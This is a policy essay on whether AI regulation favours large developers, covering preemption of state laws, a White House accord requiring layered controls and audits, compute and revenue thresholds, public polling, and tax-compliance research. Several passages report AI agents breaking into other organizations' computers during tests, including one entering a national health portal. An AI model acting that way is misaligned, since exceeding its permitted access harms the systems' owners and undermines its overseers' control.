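Much depends on what the companies want to agree on. Developers that share test methods can still compete on everything else. If they agree to improve their models more slowly, customers get worse products than they otherwise would, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent, even if the slowdown makes everyone safer. The episode is good evidence that large developers ask for special treatment, but not that they receive it, because neither Congress nor any agency had granted a waiver when the consumers sued.

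### The push to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei recalled that most of the AI industry at one point wanted to preempt all state regulation with no apparent federal replacement. Opponents could fairly call that an escape from the law.

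OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is less one-sided. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, including yearly independent audits, and then override state laws on the same risks. It argues that the most important risks are national or international and that a single set of rules would give companies certainty. States would still regulate other matters, such as child protection.

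The most capable models would also need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, before release. However, the center could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the center missed its deadline. An underfunded center would therefore burden OpenAI very little.

Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published the plan in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Few start-ups could arrange such a meeting, but a start-up might gain more than OpenAI from a single set of rules because it has fewer lawyers to compare 50 state laws. The present burden is easy to exaggerate, though, because only three states have laws aimed at the most advanced models, and those laws are very similar.

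Teachout's concern about enforcement is harder to answer. State officials moved faster than federal ones after the break-ins, and California is suing OpenAI under general laws on business practices and public nuisance. A preemption clause that covered only AI safety statutes would still allow such lawsuits, but a broader one could end them. The clause is therefore probably the first thing to check when judging whether a preemption bill favors large developers.

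### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the clearest example of large developers policing themselves with official approval. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should have internal controls on its models, including some that stop the models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any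 problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that ignores them.

The companies have since agreed to hire the outside auditors by the end of December. Mascellino adds that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, so they may help decide what their own auditors check.

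Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body since July. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and it would define, among other things, how companies report incidents. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it did not notify the government until 10 September. If governments adopted the body's definitions, that would be strong evidence for Stoller's claim that the companies write their own rules.

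The accord fits Teachout's account better than Carney's. It places no burden on small rivals, so the signatories can't use it to drive them out of business. But the signatories may gain if Congress decides that a voluntary promise makes a binding law unnecessary.

### Thresholds based on computing power and revenue

Supporters of unequal rules argue that fairness means treating similar companies alike, and that a start-up with a small model is not in OpenAI's position. They think a developer's duties should grow with the harm its models could do and the money it has to prevent that harm. Legislators cannot measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet, so they use computing power as a substitute, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They use revenue to judge what a company can afford.

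The table applies the EU and California thresholds to four imaginary developers that offer their models in both places.

| Computing operations used in training | Yearly revenue | Duties in the EU | Duties under California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $50 million | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | None |
| 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | The same, plus risk assessment, incident reports and security | None |
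| 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | The same as for 3 × 10^25 | Short report on each model and incident notices, but no civil penalty |
| 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | The same as for 3 × 10^25 | The same, plus a published risk plan and penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

The California, New York and EU laws all give the heaviest duties to developers of the most advanced models. The two American laws also apply a revenue threshold of $500 million. The EU's limits on fines, however, can weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones.

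California's law exempts almost every start-up, while the EU's paperwork requirements can apply to quite a small company. For a rough estimate, suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Reaching the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, and reaching its lower one of 10^23 would cost about $140,000. As chips get cheaper, fixed thresholds will apply to smaller developers.

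A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer earns $300 million instead of $20 billion, but California requires only the higher-earning company to publish a plan for managing the risk. Supporters can defend this by arguing that smaller companies can afford less, though a company that can pay to develop such a model can probably also afford to write a safety plan.

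Amodei told Baker that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He also said that California's law completely exempts companies with revenue below its threshold. This overstates the exemption, because those that train frontier models still have to file reports, but the law does put the heaviest duties on companies above the threshold. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law with audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would restrict Anthropic's own products.

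### Complaints from small and open-weight developers

Some defenders of small developers are unconvinced. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and of undermining start-ups with exaggerated warnings. The Decoder reports that the criticism focused on Anthropic's support for California's law. That law is a weak example of harm to start-ups, since it places no obligations on a start-up that has not trained a frontier model. A start-up could still worry that legislators will lower the thresholds later, or that large customers will demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

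Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint because a rule can have the same terms for everyone and still affect them more. The EU can order a provider to withdraw a risky model. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Amodei has supported a federal power to block models that fail safety tests. That power could also be harder on open-weight developers if the tests took into account that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

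This could be a good reason for stricter rules, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall may do more harm. Such rules would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models and compete with free ones. Amodei denies having opposed open weights and says Anthropic's proposals leave room for them. An outsider can judge such a rule without settling Amodei's motives, because the rule can both reduce a real risk and increase Anthropic's profits.

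### Where the two sides part

Both sides could accept treating developers differently when their risks differ, but they disagree about which rules meet that test. A threshold based on computing power has a plausible link to danger, while one based on revenue has a weaker link. There is a good case for an antitrust waiver that covers joint safety tests, but the case for one that covers a general slowdown is much more doubtful. A model is equally dangerous under federal and state law, so preemption is not mainly a question of risk, and its supporters have to show that a single set of rules would work better.

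They also disagree about how much it matters who proposed a rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Companies sometimes support regulation that costs them money, as Philip Morris did with tobacco. Their support does not make a rule good or bad, but it does give people a reason to look for hidden advantages. A more telling sign would be whether Anthropic still supported a slowdown after falling behind, when it would have more to gain from catching up.

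Published reasons make the dispute easier to settle. California's legislature explained in its law why it spared smaller companies, so a critic can check whether the $500 million threshold serves that purpose. The Trump administration has declined to publish its framework for the security of frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The text of the White House Accord is public, but the audit reports will go to the companies' own boards, so a start-up that suspects the auditors were too lenient with Google will have no way to check.

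## Public belief in favoritism and support for AI regulation

Suspicion of the AI industry is common, and so is support for regulating it. In recent polls, most British adults worried that their government would put the technology sector first when regulating AI, and most American voters thought technology companies had too much influence over policy. Even larger majorities wanted safety standards or independent regulation. Distrust clearly hasn't turned the public against AI rules, but it is harder to tell whether perceived favoritism slightly reduces support for them.

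### Polls on influence and favoritism

Five polls come close to measuring perceived favoritism, and four of them had sponsors that advocate for a position on technology policy. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that argues for binding AI laws and where Parker is an associate director. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) and Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) come from American groups that campaign against the power of large technology companies. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* covers a YouGov poll for the Little Tech Association, which lobbies for smaller companies. The fifth, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), comes from Verasight, a polling company that paid for its own survey.

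| Sponsor | Sample and date | Closest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 1,928 UK adults, late 2025 | 84% are concerned that the government will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI |
| Demand Progress | 2,257 likely US voters, 24–25 November 2025 | 78% say large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy |
| Tech Oversight | 1,800 registered US voters, 17–19 December 2025 | 61% say tech companies have too much influence in Washington |
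| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | 43% say the rules that AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies |
| Little Tech Association | 1,275 US adults, 6–13 July 2026 | 71% say large tech companies have too much power |

The wording probably pushed some of these figures up. Demand Progress let people answer that the companies had too much influence or not enough, or say they weren't sure. Someone who thought the companies had about the right amount had no suitable answer. The British question was about concern, and people can be concerned about something they don't think has happened yet.

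Tech Oversight also found that 54% of voters thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech and often put the industry's interests first. The alternative answer was that the administration "makes decisions based on what's best for the country", so many people may have answered based on their opinion of Trump.

Verasight offered more choices and got a more modest result. Of its respondents, 43% thought the companies' proposals mainly served the companies, 15% saw an equal mix of self-interest and public interest, 9% thought the proposals mainly protected the public, and 33% didn't know. The first answer, which described companies shaping regulations in their own favor, is the closest of the five to a belief in regulatory capture. It is plausible that a third of Americans have no view on a subject most people rarely think about.

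All five polls deal with companies' influence or power, not with whether companies escape enforcement. They could easily miss a voter who thinks the rules are good but believes nobody dares to apply them to Google.

Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* contains the closest thing to a complaint about enforcement. It describes a member of the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a discussion group of British residents, who thought penalties might prove insignificant to large technology companies. One person's remark can't show how common the belief is. It also concerns the size of fines, which could be too small to hurt a large company even if the regulator treated every company the same.

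### Blame for the break-ins

YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for incidents in which AI systems had entered other organizations' computers during tests. Most (56%) named the company that built and deployed the system, 14% named individual researchers or engineers, 8% named government or regulators, and 7% named the organization whose systems the AI had entered.

Hardly anyone in the YouGov poll blamed the authorities first, which weakens the idea that such incidents damage their standing. But YouGov asked who was responsible for the break-ins, not for the lack of penalties. People who blame someone else for a break-in might still blame the authorities for failing to penalize it.

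Most of the same respondents wanted tougher treatment of the companies. About 64% supported legal liability for damage caused by a company's AI, and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing. Only 24% favored self-regulation and voluntary codes. Only 42% supported independent audits before deployment, whereas 89% in Verasight's American poll supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The two countries may differ, but the proposals are so similar that the wide gap probably has more to do with how the pollsters asked.

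### Support for rules

American polls from the fall of 2026 show strong support for regulation after the break-ins became public. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report published on 30 September, found that 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. About 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The question about independent standards is the better test of support because it mentions a downside, and many people will agree to "guardrails" without having any particular rule in mind.

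*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. When asked which was more important for the country, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The same share, 73%, worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

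Other polls suggest that Americans would like an overseer that neither party controls. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard and Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. An Associated Press poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found little confidence in either party to manage AI. People who distrust the current authorities may therefore ask for a different one instead of giving up on regulation. In Britain, the most popular proposals also involve independent oversight.

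There is little sign that support for AI rules fell after the break-ins became public in July, as it should have if the absence of penalties were making people give up on regulation. In a November 2025 Demand Progress poll, 86% of likely voters said developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, the same share that backed independent standards in Quinnipiac's September poll. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison could miss a change of a few points in either direction. Support also had little room to rise. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against an increase in demand for rules after the break-ins than against a large fall.

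### How far the two opinions must overlap

In the Ada Lovelace sample, 84% of people were concerned about favoritism and 89% wanted an independent AI regulator. These totals imply that at least 73% held both views, because even if all of the 16% who were not concerned wanted a regulator, the other 73% who wanted one must have been concerned. At least 87% of the people concerned about favoritism (73 of 84) therefore wanted an independent regulator.

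The result depends slightly on what the 89% agreed to. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that they support an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Parker reports that they consider independent AI regulation important, which is a weaker statement. However, 89% in the same poll also wanted the government or regulators to have the power to halt the use of harmful AI products, so the same bound applies to a demand that clearly involves enforcement.

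The totals can't show whether people who fear favoritism support regulation less than everyone else. The table gives the two extremes for each of three polls. In the Verasight poll, support means wanting companies to be required to publish their safety test results.

| Poll | See or fear favoritism | Support the rule | Support if suspicion lowers it as much as possible | Support if suspicion raises it as much as possible |
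|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 84% | 89% | 87% of the suspicious, 100% of others | 100% of the suspicious, 31% of others |
| Demand Progress | 78% | 86% | 82% of the suspicious, 100% of others | 100% of the suspicious, 36% of others |
| Verasight | 43% | 89% | 74% of the suspicious, 100% of others | 100% of the suspicious, 81% of others |

People who see favoritism could have been as much as 26 percentage points less likely than others to support the rule, in which case about three quarters of them still supported it. At the other extreme, suspicion of favoritism could be the main reason regulation is so popular in Britain. Both extremes are unlikely, but the totals are consistent with either. Pollsters could settle the question without new interviews by adding a table that compares support among people who do and don't see favoritism.

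Distrust of the AI industry also overlaps with support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and at least 60% must have both distrusted those leaders and wanted independent safety standards.

### Confidence in government among Democrats and Republicans

Large majorities of Americans want the government to regulate AI, but most doubt it can do so well. In February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

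The change of president in January 2025 provides a rough test of whether these doubts reduce support for regulation. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| 2026 | 74% | 61% |

In June 2026, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans thought the government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). If people only wanted to give power to a regulator they trusted, Democrats should have been much less willing than Republicans to empower the federal government.

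Democrats usually favor regulation more than Republicans do, so distrust might have lowered their support from an even higher level. Demand Progress' results make this less likely. When asked about business in general, 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much. When asked about AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did. Democrats were at least as worried about weak regulation of AI as about weak regulation in general, even though their party was out of power. The parties agree on AI mainly because far more Republicans worry about weak regulation of AI than of business in general.

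The polls still compare whole parties, so they don't show whether the people in each party with the least confidence in the government are the ones who oppose giving it power. Most of these people also lost confidence for reasons other than a belief that regulators favored large developers. Many Democrats, for example, probably just dislike the Trump administration.

### A study of seven countries

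The best evidence on individuals comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, which Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents first rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3, and the lowest country average, in India, was 4.8, still above the midpoint of 4.

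They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers assemble imaginary proposals from random features and work out which features make people choose one proposal over another. The proposals for regulating AI varied in their aim (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally). Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, participants chose their preferred proposal and rated both from 1 to 7.

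People were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. They were 2.9 points less likely to choose it if technology firms developed it, and about 2.9 points more likely if it was international. So people preferred public authority, but they cared much more about a proposal's purpose. By Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates, people would choose a national safety proposal from technology firms about 53% of the time, and a national innovation proposal from the government about 44% of the time.

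The preference for government was 4.6 percentage points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but close to zero in the workplace. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authorities, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The preference for government was stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, where the reported differences imply it was only about half a percentage point. Many people may therefore have had no firm opinion about who should write AI rules until the survey made them think about it.

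About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same without them. Surveys that recruit online also tend to miss less educated people, so a few less educated participants counted heavily in the averages for Britain, India and South Africa.

### Trust and support for AI regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people in the same country who were similar in age, education, income, political views and attitudes toward AI. They found no significant association between support for AI regulation and trust in either government or technology firms.

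People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with low trust. This difference was not statistically significant, because the true difference could reasonably lie anywhere from 0.03 points lower to 0.28 points higher. The range for trust in technology firms was almost the same. By comparison, people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk.

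These ranges rule out the idea that distrustful people have largely turned against AI regulation. They might be slightly less supportive, by up to about 0.3 points, but are unlikely to be much more supportive, which seems to count against the economic theory that distrust increases demand for regulation. In a second analysis, which divided people into supporters and everyone else, trust in technology firms did have a statistically significant link to support. The odds of supporting regulation were about 30% higher for people with high trust than for those with low trust, the opposite of what that theory predicts. This may be because some people give high scores to almost any survey question.

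But the study could have missed a real effect of distrust. Distrusting OpenAI might lead people to see AI as riskier and therefore want more regulation. Because Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with similar views of the risk, their estimate would leave out most of this effect. Their method is reasonable if views of risk come first and distrust follows.

Opposite reactions to distrust could also cancel out, as the findings of *Radical Distrust* suggest. A study could check for this by measuring how widely opinions vary among people with low trust.

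Neither trust question mentioned favoritism, so someone who generally trusts the government but thinks it is too soft on Google would count as trusting.

People with more trust in government more strongly preferred government-written rules. People with more trust in technology firms had a weaker preference for them, but still slightly favored the government. Trust seems to affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules at all. These comparisons deserve less weight than the main experiment because they were exploratory, meaning Lundgren and Tallberg had not committed to them before seeing the data.

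### Fair procedures and attitudes toward government

Favoritism can do more damage to confidence in a regulator than to support for regulation. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) combined results from 69 samples totaling 50,814 people. The studies compared how fair people thought political authorities' procedures were with their trust in, approval of, satisfaction with or willingness to vote for the officials involved.

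The average correlation was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.51 for attitudes toward political institutions or the whole system and 0.40 for attitudes toward particular rules, plans and decisions. Gulevich and colleagues found no significant difference between democracies and authoritarian countries, or between real and imaginary situations.

People who think the AI Office is fair are therefore likely to have more confidence in it, and the link with accepting its decisions is likely to be somewhat weaker. People can lack that confidence or reject those decisions and still think AI needs regulation, which would explain how Americans can overwhelmingly support AI rules while two thirds of them doubt the government's ability to regulate. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI* and Brookings' review *What the public thinks about AI and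 the implications for governance* also report broad support for regulation and limited trust in companies and governments to carry it out.

However, a correlation of 0.40 is still substantial. If people thought a particular AI law came out of an unfair process, they would probably like it less, even if they wanted a different AI law in its place. A poll about regulation in general would not detect this drop in support. The drop matters more to supporters of a specific bill than general enthusiasm for regulation does, because legislators vote on specific bills.

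Gulevich and colleagues left out studies that measured only one element of fairness, such as impartiality, so their results don't show how much favoritism matters compared with a lack of respect or of a chance to be heard. They also excluded studies of how fairly private companies treat citizens. The results varied greatly, almost entirely because of differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average correlation of 0.43 is a poor guide to any single case. The correlations also don't show which opinion came first.

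### Experiments on who writes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint study also tested the effect of industry involvement by randomly varying whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules. Respondents rated proposals developed by firms only 0.07 points lower on a 7-point scale than those developed by governments. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so people did not reject rules written by companies.

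Still, openly asking companies to write rules is different from favoring them. Participants might think technology firms understand AI better than officials do, and see nothing dishonest in using that knowledge. People might react far more strongly if they learned that a government had promised independent rules and then let OpenAI draft them in private. The participants also had no particular company in mind, whereas a real dispute would involve companies and politicians they already had opinions about.

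Verasight's June survey shows that naming a proposal's sponsor can affect support for it. The survey asked about a proposed law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a random group of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 64% among those given his name and 69% among the rest. Among Republicans, it was 48% with the name and 59% without it. A safety rule might similarly lose some support if people knew that a company they disliked had proposed it. But Sanders is a well-known left-wing politician, so the drop among Republicans may reflect party loyalty more than suspicion of the proposer's motives.

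Neither experiment varied how strictly anyone would enforce the rules. In a direct test, some participants would read that a regulator fined a developer for breaking an AI safety law, others that it dropped the case because the developer had friends in government, and others that it dropped the case for lack of evidence. Researchers would then ask separately whether the law should exist, whether the regulator should keep its powers, and whether participants would report a violation to it. If participants still supported the law but became less willing to report violations, opinion polls about the law would not detect the change.

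## Whether people break rules when the powerful escape them

Most people who distrust AI companies and the government still tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but polls can't show whether they would obey the rules. Much of the best evidence on obedience comes from taxes, where people have a reason to cheat and often leave a record of what they did. This evidence suggests that news of the powerful escaping a rule reduces trust more consistently than it reduces compliance.

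### Legitimacy and obedience

Across 64 studies published or conducted between 1990 and early 2018, people who thought an authority's procedures were fair were more likely to see it as legitimate, and people who saw it as legitimate were more likely to comply with the law. Perceived fairness also had a direct link with compliance, separate from legitimacy, but that link was relatively weak. It was not reliable in longitudinal studies, which survey the same people more than once and so can show whether a belief came before the behavior.

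The longitudinal studies did support the other two links, so fair procedures might still improve compliance by making an authority seem more legitimate, as Tyler claims. However, results varied widely between studies, and favoritism is only one kind of unfairness. A driver who calls the police unfair may be complaining about a rude officer. The 64 studies are much better evidence that legitimacy matters than that a visible exemption would destroy it.

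### Two experiments with taxpayers

Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2022), in *The Propagation of Unethical Behaviours*, told Italians about tax evasion and then gave them a chance to cheat. They first asked economists working in Italy how much income different groups hide from the tax authorities. The 105 who replied disagreed so much that the researchers could truthfully show people very different figures. Some people watched a video in which economists estimated that top earners hide around 65% of their income and bottom earners around 25%. For others, the video reversed the two figures, or gave 65% for both groups, or 25% for both.

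Each person then watched a video of a die roll and reported the number. Anyone who reported a six earned an extra 25 cents, a third of the basic payment. The researchers knew which roll each person had seen, so they could tell who lied. Among the 2,847 people in these four groups who did not see a six, about 29% claimed they had. The table shows the cheating rates implied by the researchers' estimates.

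| Share of income hidden, according to the video | Cheating by people with above-median incomes | Cheating by people with below-median incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Top earners 65%, bottom earners 25% | 35% | 28% |
| Both 65% | 26% | 29% |
| Top earners 25%, bottom earners 65% | 26% | 31% |
| Both 25% | 28% | 30% |

Richer people cheated more when the rich looked like the worst offenders. Among poorer people, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This fits poorly with the idea that people cheat out of resentment, because the poorer half had more to resent. The richer half may instead have been copying people they saw as similar to themselves.

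Poorer Italians who came to believe that the rich hide more income did not cheat more, but they did trust others less, as did richer Italians. A 40-percentage-point increase in that belief lowered trust by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a 10-point scale. It also slightly increased agreement that redistribution is one of a government's most important functions.

The result for richer people could be due to chance. Martinangeli and Windsteiger had predicted that people would cheat more after hearing about more evasion overall, but people cheated about as much when told that both groups hid 65% as when told that both hid 25%. They argue that viewers could not tell whether 65% was a lot without a lower figure to compare it with, which is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Their comparison of richer and poorer respondents also went beyond the plan they had registered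 in advance. In addition, the videos described evasion by the rich without suggesting that the tax authorities allowed it.

*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) studies property tax appeals, a legal way to pay less tax. Homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, pay tax on the county's estimate of their home's value and can appeal if they think it is too high. In 2021, 49% of households in the most expensive 1% of homes appealed, compared with 8% of households in homes worth between $200,000 and $249,999. In spring 2022, the researchers surveyed 3,681 homeowners, told a random half of them the 49% figure, and later checked county records to see who had appealed.

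Homeowners' first guesses about how often the richest 1% appealed were off by 29 percentage points on average, and those who saw the true figure moved most of the way toward it. People who came to believe that the rich appealed more often also thought the gap between rich and ordinary households was less fair, but they were no more likely to appeal themselves. When a homeowner's estimate for the richest 1% rose by 10 percentage points, their own chance of appealing fell by about 0.3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 2 points with 90% confidence. For comparison, about 45% of homeowners who received no information appealed.

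Expected savings had a clearer effect, with each extra $100 raising homeowners' chance of appealing by 1.3 percentage points. The behavior of the rich had no effect, although 70% of the 84 experts surveyed had expected it to lead to more appeals.

These homeowners did dislike the rich using appeals. When the researchers offered to help another household file one, about a third of the homeowners were willing to give up $30 to prevent it if that household was in the richest 1%. Only 4% would give up that much if it was one of the poorest. Each homeowner had a one in 100 chance that the researchers would carry out one of their choices, so these answers could cost them real money.

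Still, the experiment is a weak test of what people do when unfairness angers them, because the information barely changed how unfair they thought the system was. Raising homeowners' estimate of the appeal rate among the rich by 10 percentage points lowered their fairness rating by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect appeared only when the researchers analyzed all the groups together. Most homeowners already knew that the rich appeal more, and an unexpected scandal might have affected them differently.

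### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that an appeal is a legal right, while lying about a die roll is dishonest. In Dallas, 83% of homeowners who received no information said it was always justifiable to reduce a tax bill lawfully, so few of them needed a bad example from the rich as an excuse. Holz and colleagues accept that such examples could matter more for evasion or for kinds of avoidance that people disapprove of.

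The two experiments also measured very different behavior. An Italian participant could cheat with one click, minutes after watching the video, without risking a penalty. A homeowner had to fill in a form and perhaps argue the case at a hearing, and had up to three weeks to cool down. But the homeowner might save hundreds of dollars, while the Italian gained 25 cents. People may decide whether to lie for 25 cents based on their mood, but think about the money when hundreds of dollars are at stake.

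The comparison people saw may also have mattered. The Italian effect appeared only when the video contrasted dishonest rich people with more honest poor people. In Dallas, the researchers randomly assigned each homeowner to learn about the rich, households like their own, both or neither, so many saw no such contrast.

*Paying Your Fair Share* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2024) found that American homeowners were less likely to appeal their property taxes if they believed other households paid a higher average tax rate. This fits conditional cooperation, but it suggests people care more about whether the average household pays its share than about what the richest 1% pay. If businesses react to AI rules in the same way, a regulator might gain more by showing that most businesses label their deepfakes than by making an example of Google.

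What people are told about rule-breaking can also affect how much they tolerate it. In *Tax morale and the role of social norms and reciprocity*, Doerrenberg and Peichl (2017) surveyed about 3,500 Germans on how justifiable it is to evade taxes. One group first read that people in industrialized countries evade about 10% of taxes. This group was slightly more tolerant of evasion than people who had not read this, though the difference was not significant in every analysis. Another group also read that the missing money could increase German spending on education by about 50%, and was less tolerant than the group that read only the 10% figure. The differences were only two or three percentage points, and the experiment measured opinions rather than tax payments.

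### Britain's poll tax

A rule that people consider unfair can cause far more disobedience than these experiments did. In 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax in England and Wales with the poll tax, a flat charge on almost every adult regardless of income or wealth. *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2019) compares what 346 local councils were owed with what they collected between 1980 and 2009. The average shortfall, which the paper treats as evasion, was just under 3% before the poll tax and between 10% and 15% while it was in force.

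The government abolished the poll tax in 1993 and went back to taxing property, but evasion still averaged 6.3% over the next two years. Councils with the most poll tax evasion still had more evasion than the others until about 2002, although the two groups had similar rates before 1990. The economists estimate that the episode cost about £5 billion in lost revenue at 2009 prices, half of it after abolition.

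They explain the slow recovery by reputation. When nearly everyone pays, a person whose neighbors find out about an unpaid bill looks bad, but it is less embarrassing when many others haven't paid either. Evasion in one year therefore depends partly on evasion in the year before. In a simple version of their model, the excess evasion shrinks by the same proportion each year:

excess evasion after t years = initial excess × λ^t

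Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly last year's evasion affects this year's. If λ were 0.7, an initial excess of 10 percentage points would fall to 7 points after one year, 4.9 after two and 0.3 after ten. If reputation played no part, λ would be zero and the excess would vanish along with the unfair tax. This is less alarming than the threshold model described earlier, in which compliance could collapse and never recover, but with λ at 0.7 the excess would still take about a decade to nearly disappear.

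Some of the evasion may have had other causes. Councils run by the Labour Party had more evasion, perhaps because they were reluctant to enforce a Conservative tax. However, the slow recovery remained when the economists accounted for Labour control. It also did not appear in local business taxes, as it probably would have if some councils were just bad at collecting money. These checks are less informative about the initial jump in evasion. VoxEU's *Norms of tax compliance* concedes that people might at first have refused to pay because they expected lax enforcement. Many renters and students also owed a local tax directly for the first time, and evasion was higher where bills were higher, so some people may have been unable to pay.

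Many people thought the poll tax was unfair because a millionaire and a cleaner in the same area owed the same amount, so perceived favoritism was not the main problem. The tax also took money directly from the people who objected to it, whereas an exemption for OpenAI would cost most people nothing they would notice.

### Cummings's lockdown journey

The Cummings affair is much closer to favoritism. In May 2020 the press revealed that Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to British prime minister Boris Johnson, had traveled to Durham and Barnard Castle during the COVID-19 lockdown. Other senior figures who had broken lockdown rules had promptly apologized and resigned, but Cummings did neither at the time, and the government defended him.

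Researchers at University College London collected 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. According to PoliticsHome, these showed a clear drop in confidence in the government starting on 22 May, when the story broke, and no recovery in the following weeks. But Nuffield Foundation's *More than half of young adults not ‘strictly’ sticking to lockdown guidelines* reports that confidence in England had already fallen from five to about four on a seven-point scale by mid-May. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the affair might have been a "last straw" for people whose trust was already low.

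The evidence that people then broke the rules is much weaker. Compliance was also falling before the story broke. In the week of 11–17 May, fewer than half of younger adults said they were following the rules completely, though 95% of all adults reported reasonable or good compliance. The Nuffield Foundation's *Just over half of adults ‘strictly’ sticking to lockdown guidelines* covers the following week, which includes the first days of the scandal, and describes compliance as still falling but relatively high. To make a good case that the Cummings scandal reduced compliance, a survey would need to show that the decline sped up after 22 May.

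Smartphone data have a similar weakness. *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?* (Calcea, 2020) found that driving and walking increased sharply while the story was in the news, but warned that a causal link is hard to prove. England had also allowed unlimited outdoor exercise since mid-May, so people who walked more weren't necessarily breaking a rule.

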